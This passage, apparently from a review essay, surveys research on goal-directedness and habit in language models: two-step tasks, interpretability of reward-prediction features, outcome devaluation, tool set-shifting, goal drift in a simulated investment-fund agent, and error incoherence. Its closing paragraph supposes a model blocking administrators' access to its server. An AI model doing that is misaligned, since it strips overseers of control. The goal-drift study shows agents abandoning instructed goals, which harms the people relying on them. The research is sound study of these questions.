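where "reward" is 1 if the last trip brought treasure and "common" is 1 if the ship reached the planet it was named after. The score is b₃, which measures how much more a reward encourages repetition after a common transition than after a rare one. For a purely model-free learner it should be about zero. The researchers then rescaled the score so that random choice gets 0 and the average person gets 1.

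The commercial models that could do the task scored at least as high as people, and GPT-4 scored well above them. Larger models tended to score higher. In five models, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the score by 65% on average, and asking the model to first identify the relevant principles raised it by 119%. A low score may therefore reflect how a model approached the task rather than what it could do, just as people plan less when the stakes are low.

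A high score is harder to interpret because the name of each ship indicated its usual destination, which people in the original experiment had to learn. A model could get a high score for planning by choosing the ship named after the planet that has given the best rewards, without comparing what each ship is likely to bring.

### Similar scores and similar mechanisms

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for reward prediction errors inside Llama 3 70B as it learned from a list of past rounds. In their simplified two-step task, a given first choice always led to the same state, where a second choice brought the reward. Llama played 100 games of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds of each game, and often found the best route. A smaller version of Llama did no better than chance.

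The researchers trained a second network to break Llama's internal activity into separate features. One feature's activity had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction errors of a simulated model-free learner. When they switched this feature off, Llama earned less and its choices looked less like those of a model-free learner. So a network trained only to predict text can use something like a reward prediction error while its connections stay fixed.

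This does not show that Llama relied on stored values instead of planning. The researchers did not compare its choices with a planner's, and a planner would have behaved similarly because the task had no rare transitions. They did test a pure repetition rule, which predicted Llama's choices worse than chance. That differs from recent accounts of human habit, although seven rounds of random choices gave Llama little worth repeating.

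In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) warn against the "ascription fallacy", which is inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like behaviour. Their main example is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 experiments. Those researchers presented it in 2025 as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. In the two-step task, Centaur's average score is equivalent to giving a probability of about 60% to whatever the person chose. The equivalent figure is about 56% for a standard model that mixes planning and model-free learning, and 50% for guessing.

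Da Pelo and colleagues gave five ordinary models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a description of the task's reward scheme. These models predicted human choices about as well as Centaur did, without Centaur's training on such choices. The comparison is rough because the researchers had to estimate each model's probabilities by asking it the same question 150 times. Still, it shows that a model can predict human choices well in this task without being trained on them, let alone working like a person.

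They also rated how closely Centaur's mechanism matches the human one, and gave it 0.17 out of 1. This rating is less convincing. They gave Centaur no credit for learning from prediction errors because its connections stay fixed during the task, but Demircan and colleagues had found prediction-error signals in the activity of a closely related model with fixed connections. The rating also depends on the assumption that people combine stored values with planning, which critics of the human two-step task dispute.

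### Making an outcome worthless to an agent

Outcome devaluation would test more directly whether a model acts to achieve a result. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) explain how to run this test on a language-model agent, a model that acts over many steps and sees what its actions achieve. They propose the experiment as a way to study compulsive behaviour but have not run it.

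The researchers would first use rewards to train the agent to respond to certain cues. One copy would get brief training and an identical copy would get much more. They would then make one of the outcomes worthless and test both copies without feedback, so that neither could learn from the test. If only the heavily trained copy kept responding for that outcome, and it had retained the link between each response and its outcome, that would suggest a habit. If both copies kept responding and neither had learned much about the outcomes, weak goal-directed control would be the more likely explanation.

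As a further step, researchers could silence the pathway in the network that leads from cue to response, much as earlier experiments inactivated part of a rat's striatum. If the agent then stopped working for the worthless outcome, that would show that a habit had been overriding its information about the outcome's value. This test requires finding separate parts for habit and goal pursuit, which a language model may not have.

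Researchers could make the outcome worthless in two ways. Suppose an agent has learned that one tool earns blue tickets and another earns green ones. The researchers could tell it that blue tickets are now worthless, or they could let it discover this by exchanging its tickets. The exchange would have to take place away from the tools, or the agent's stored value for the blue tool would fall too.

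An agent that reads the announcement may treat it as an instruction to stop. Its training data also includes many accounts of people who give up on worthless things and of people who carry on out of habit, so it could produce either pattern by imitating those accounts. An agent that gets no announcement has to notice the change itself and connect it with the right tool.

The way people learn something can also affect what they learn. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which some people received a shock after seeing a face, some watched another person receive one, and some only heard that a shock would follow the face. As long as people could see the face clearly, they responded with the same fear however they had learned about the danger. When the face appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, the people who had only been told about the shock did not respond.

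Schulz and Scheuber therefore want a third copy of the agent to read a description of the training instead of going through it. If this copy behaved like the trained one, the result could have come from reading alone. They would also ask models from other developers to predict the outcome. They tried this on an earlier study in which GPT-4 gave more anxious answers to a questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and calmer ones after a relaxation text. Three models from 2024 and 2025 predicted the direction and size of both changes for a human reader. GPT-4's answers were no evidence of anxiety, because text about people was enough to predict them.

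Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies of psychiatric or similar states in machines, using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to classify them. None of the studies of text-trained models had ruled out this explanation with either check. In their own experiment, which is the closest to the rat work, they gave pairs of identical small language models the same actions and the same number of rewards, but only one model's rewards in each pair depended on what it did. That model later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. This suggests that a language model can be affected by whether its rewards depend on its actions, much as rats were when experimenters broke the link between pressing a lever and getting food. But Schulz and Scheuber have not yet tested a copy of the model that only reads about the training.

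### When a tool silently stops working

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person learns a rule for sorting cards and the experimenter then changes it without warning. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave a similar test to four models from 2026. Each agent had three groups of tools that did the same job, finding meeting times, under different names. Only one group worked at any time, and the others returned a failure message.

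The working group changed without notice after turn 15. At turn 40, Ye split each run into three versions. In one, the working group stayed the same; in another, the agent's original group worked again; and in the third, a group that had never worked before became the only working group. Each model did 16 runs. The table shows how often the agents completed their task after turn 40, and in how many periods over the whole experiment they used the same combination of groups on every turn.

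| Model | No change | Original group works again | New group works | Periods with one fixed routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 50% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 66% |

GPT-5.5 succeeded partly by calling several groups in the same turn. This lowers its score on Ye's main measure of flexibility, which multiplies together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. An agent that always calls the working group and one other sends half its calls to the working group, so its score after two changes is a quarter, even if it completes every task.

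Ye then added an instruction to reuse whatever tool had worked last and to switch after a failure. GPT-5.5's average flexibility score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, but the other two models' scores hardly changed. Like some overtrained rats, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could do more than their usual behaviour showed. Tool descriptions also affected behaviour. In a cloud storage test, GPT-5.5 called all five groups when Ye described them as parts of one service, but only about one per turn when Ye described them as competitors.

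This test differs from outcome devaluation because the agent still has a reason to find a meeting time and sees a failure message whenever it picks the wrong tool. A model-free learner could also adapt, so success is weak evidence of planning. Failure to adapt is better evidence of rigidity, but only if the agent had settled on the old group. Ye points out that some agents may never have settled on it, or may still have been trying the alternatives.

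The models' connections were fixed during these runs, so practice could not have strengthened them. But the models' earlier calls stayed in the text they were reading, and a system trained to continue text may also continue a pattern of calls. If so, a model with fixed connections can acquire something like a habit of repeating calls, which would disappear when it started a new conversation.

### Holding on to a goal

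In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would keep a goal when their surroundings pushed them towards another, whereas Ye's agents had to change their methods while their task stayed the same. They put four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku) in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received emails and news articles that contained arguments for the other goal but no direct instructions to switch.

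The researchers measured goal drift as the fall, under this pressure, in the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift was 0.2. All four models drifted. When the instructions stated the goal plainly, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make money. More emphatic instructions reduced it substantially. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

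In another version, the agents had to pursue the other goal for a while as a step towards their original one. The longer this phase lasted, the more they failed to return to the original goal, which resembles the effect of overtraining in rats. The researchers also found that drift went along with a growing tendency to copy earlier patterns as the text became longer.

Drift in response to the emails is harder to interpret. The emails came from employees and people with a stake in the fund, and a human manager might reasonably change course after reading them. A high score could therefore mean that the agent had lost track of its goal, or that it took the emails to mean its employer now wanted something else.

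In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, a model from 2025, to reach a marked square in a maze it could see in full. The model made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no reliable difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

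The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. When a maze had two equally short routes, the model collected a useless key on one of them 67% of the time. This looks like a response to a familiar cue, since keys in games are usually useful. However, the instructions had explained what keys do, so the model may have collected the key as a precaution, even though it could see there was no door.

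### Consistent and scattered errors

A system that reliably pursued the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time. Hägele and colleagues therefore measured how consistent models' errors are, using the formula

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time has no bias and a variance of 4. Both models have an average squared error of 4. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

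The idea came from the survey of people's impressions of intelligence and coherence that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, published in 2023. People associated greater intelligence with less coherence, but this may reflect how they judge coherence more than how coherent minds are. A person does many more things than an ant, and so has more opportunities to appear inconsistent.

Hägele and colleagues instead tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about how an AI should behave. Errors were more scattered on questions that made the models reason for longer, but those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. Errors were still more scattered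 in the long attempts, although accuracy was about the same. This makes difficulty an unlikely explanation, but a model may also reason for longer because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

Deliberately giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, made them more accurate and slightly reduced the scattered share for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers to the same question also reduced the scatter, as expected from statistics. An agent usually cannot average over actions such as sending an email or selling a house, because it cannot undo them and try again.

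On the hardest questions, the scattered share of error, meaning the share due to variance, stayed level or rose with model size in the Qwen3 family. Larger models were not necessarily more erratic overall, because this share can rise while variance falls if bias falls by a larger proportion. For example, if total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 while the scattered share rises from 50% to 80%, variance falls from 0.20 to 0.08 and bias falls from 0.20 to 0.02.

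The researchers found this pattern clearly in small networks they trained to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so the larger networks had apparently learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

Whether a system's errors are scattered or consistent does not show whether it has a goal. High variance is evidence against a more specific ability, that of reliably carrying out a long plan, because this requires detecting and correcting mistakes.

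The tasks also gave the models little opportunity to pursue a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues think training had rewarded roughly the right thing in every case. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors will become the main kind of error as models improve. Their results are good evidence that the models of 2025 became less dependable over long tasks, but weak evidence about what goals a more dependable model would pursue.

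### Can anyone measure goal-directedness?

These tests all require researchers to decide what behaviour would serve a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this makes an objective measure impossible. They criticise a common approach that rates a system by how well observers can predict its behaviour by assuming it is pursuing a particular outcome. For example, a mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze gets a higher rating than one that wanders at random.

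If every path in the maze led into the same hole, a mouse that wanted to reach the hole would behave no differently from one that wandered. A mouse that runs straight to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or any food, or it might want to keep the cheese from another mouse. With two mice in the maze, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

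Rajcic and Søgaard do not think looking inside a system solves the problem, because two systems can pursue the same goal by different means. They trained up to 1,000 very simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to tell from each network's connection strengths which task it had learned, but did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against looking inside, because the more successful studies, such as those of the Sokoban network, read a network's activity while it worked on a problem.

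Part of the objection has a good answer, which Rajcic and Søgaard partly accept. Everitt and colleagues first test what a system can do, then compare its behaviour with the best it could achieve with those abilities. This helps to distinguish a system that cannot reach a goal from one that is not trying to. Arghal and colleagues go further by reading a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity. The model's moves broadly fitted this map, so some moves that looked aimless may have been sensible given where the map placed the model and the goal.

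Outcome devaluation is the best way to find out exactly what the mouse wants. The experimenter doesn't need a complete list of possible goals, only two that predict different behaviour. If a mouse that has eaten its fill of cheese ignores cheese but still runs for grain, it was not running for just any food. More experiments can narrow the possibilities. The experimenter chooses which goals to compare, but that choice doesn't determine what the mouse does.

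Rajcic and Søgaard accept the use of such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions. One of their examples is a language model that might block administrators' access to the server it runs on. Researchers could cancel the model's task in a simulation and see whether it still blocked access. If it stopped, it had probably been protecting the task. Otherwise, researchers would have to find out whether it had some other aim or was repeating what it had done before.
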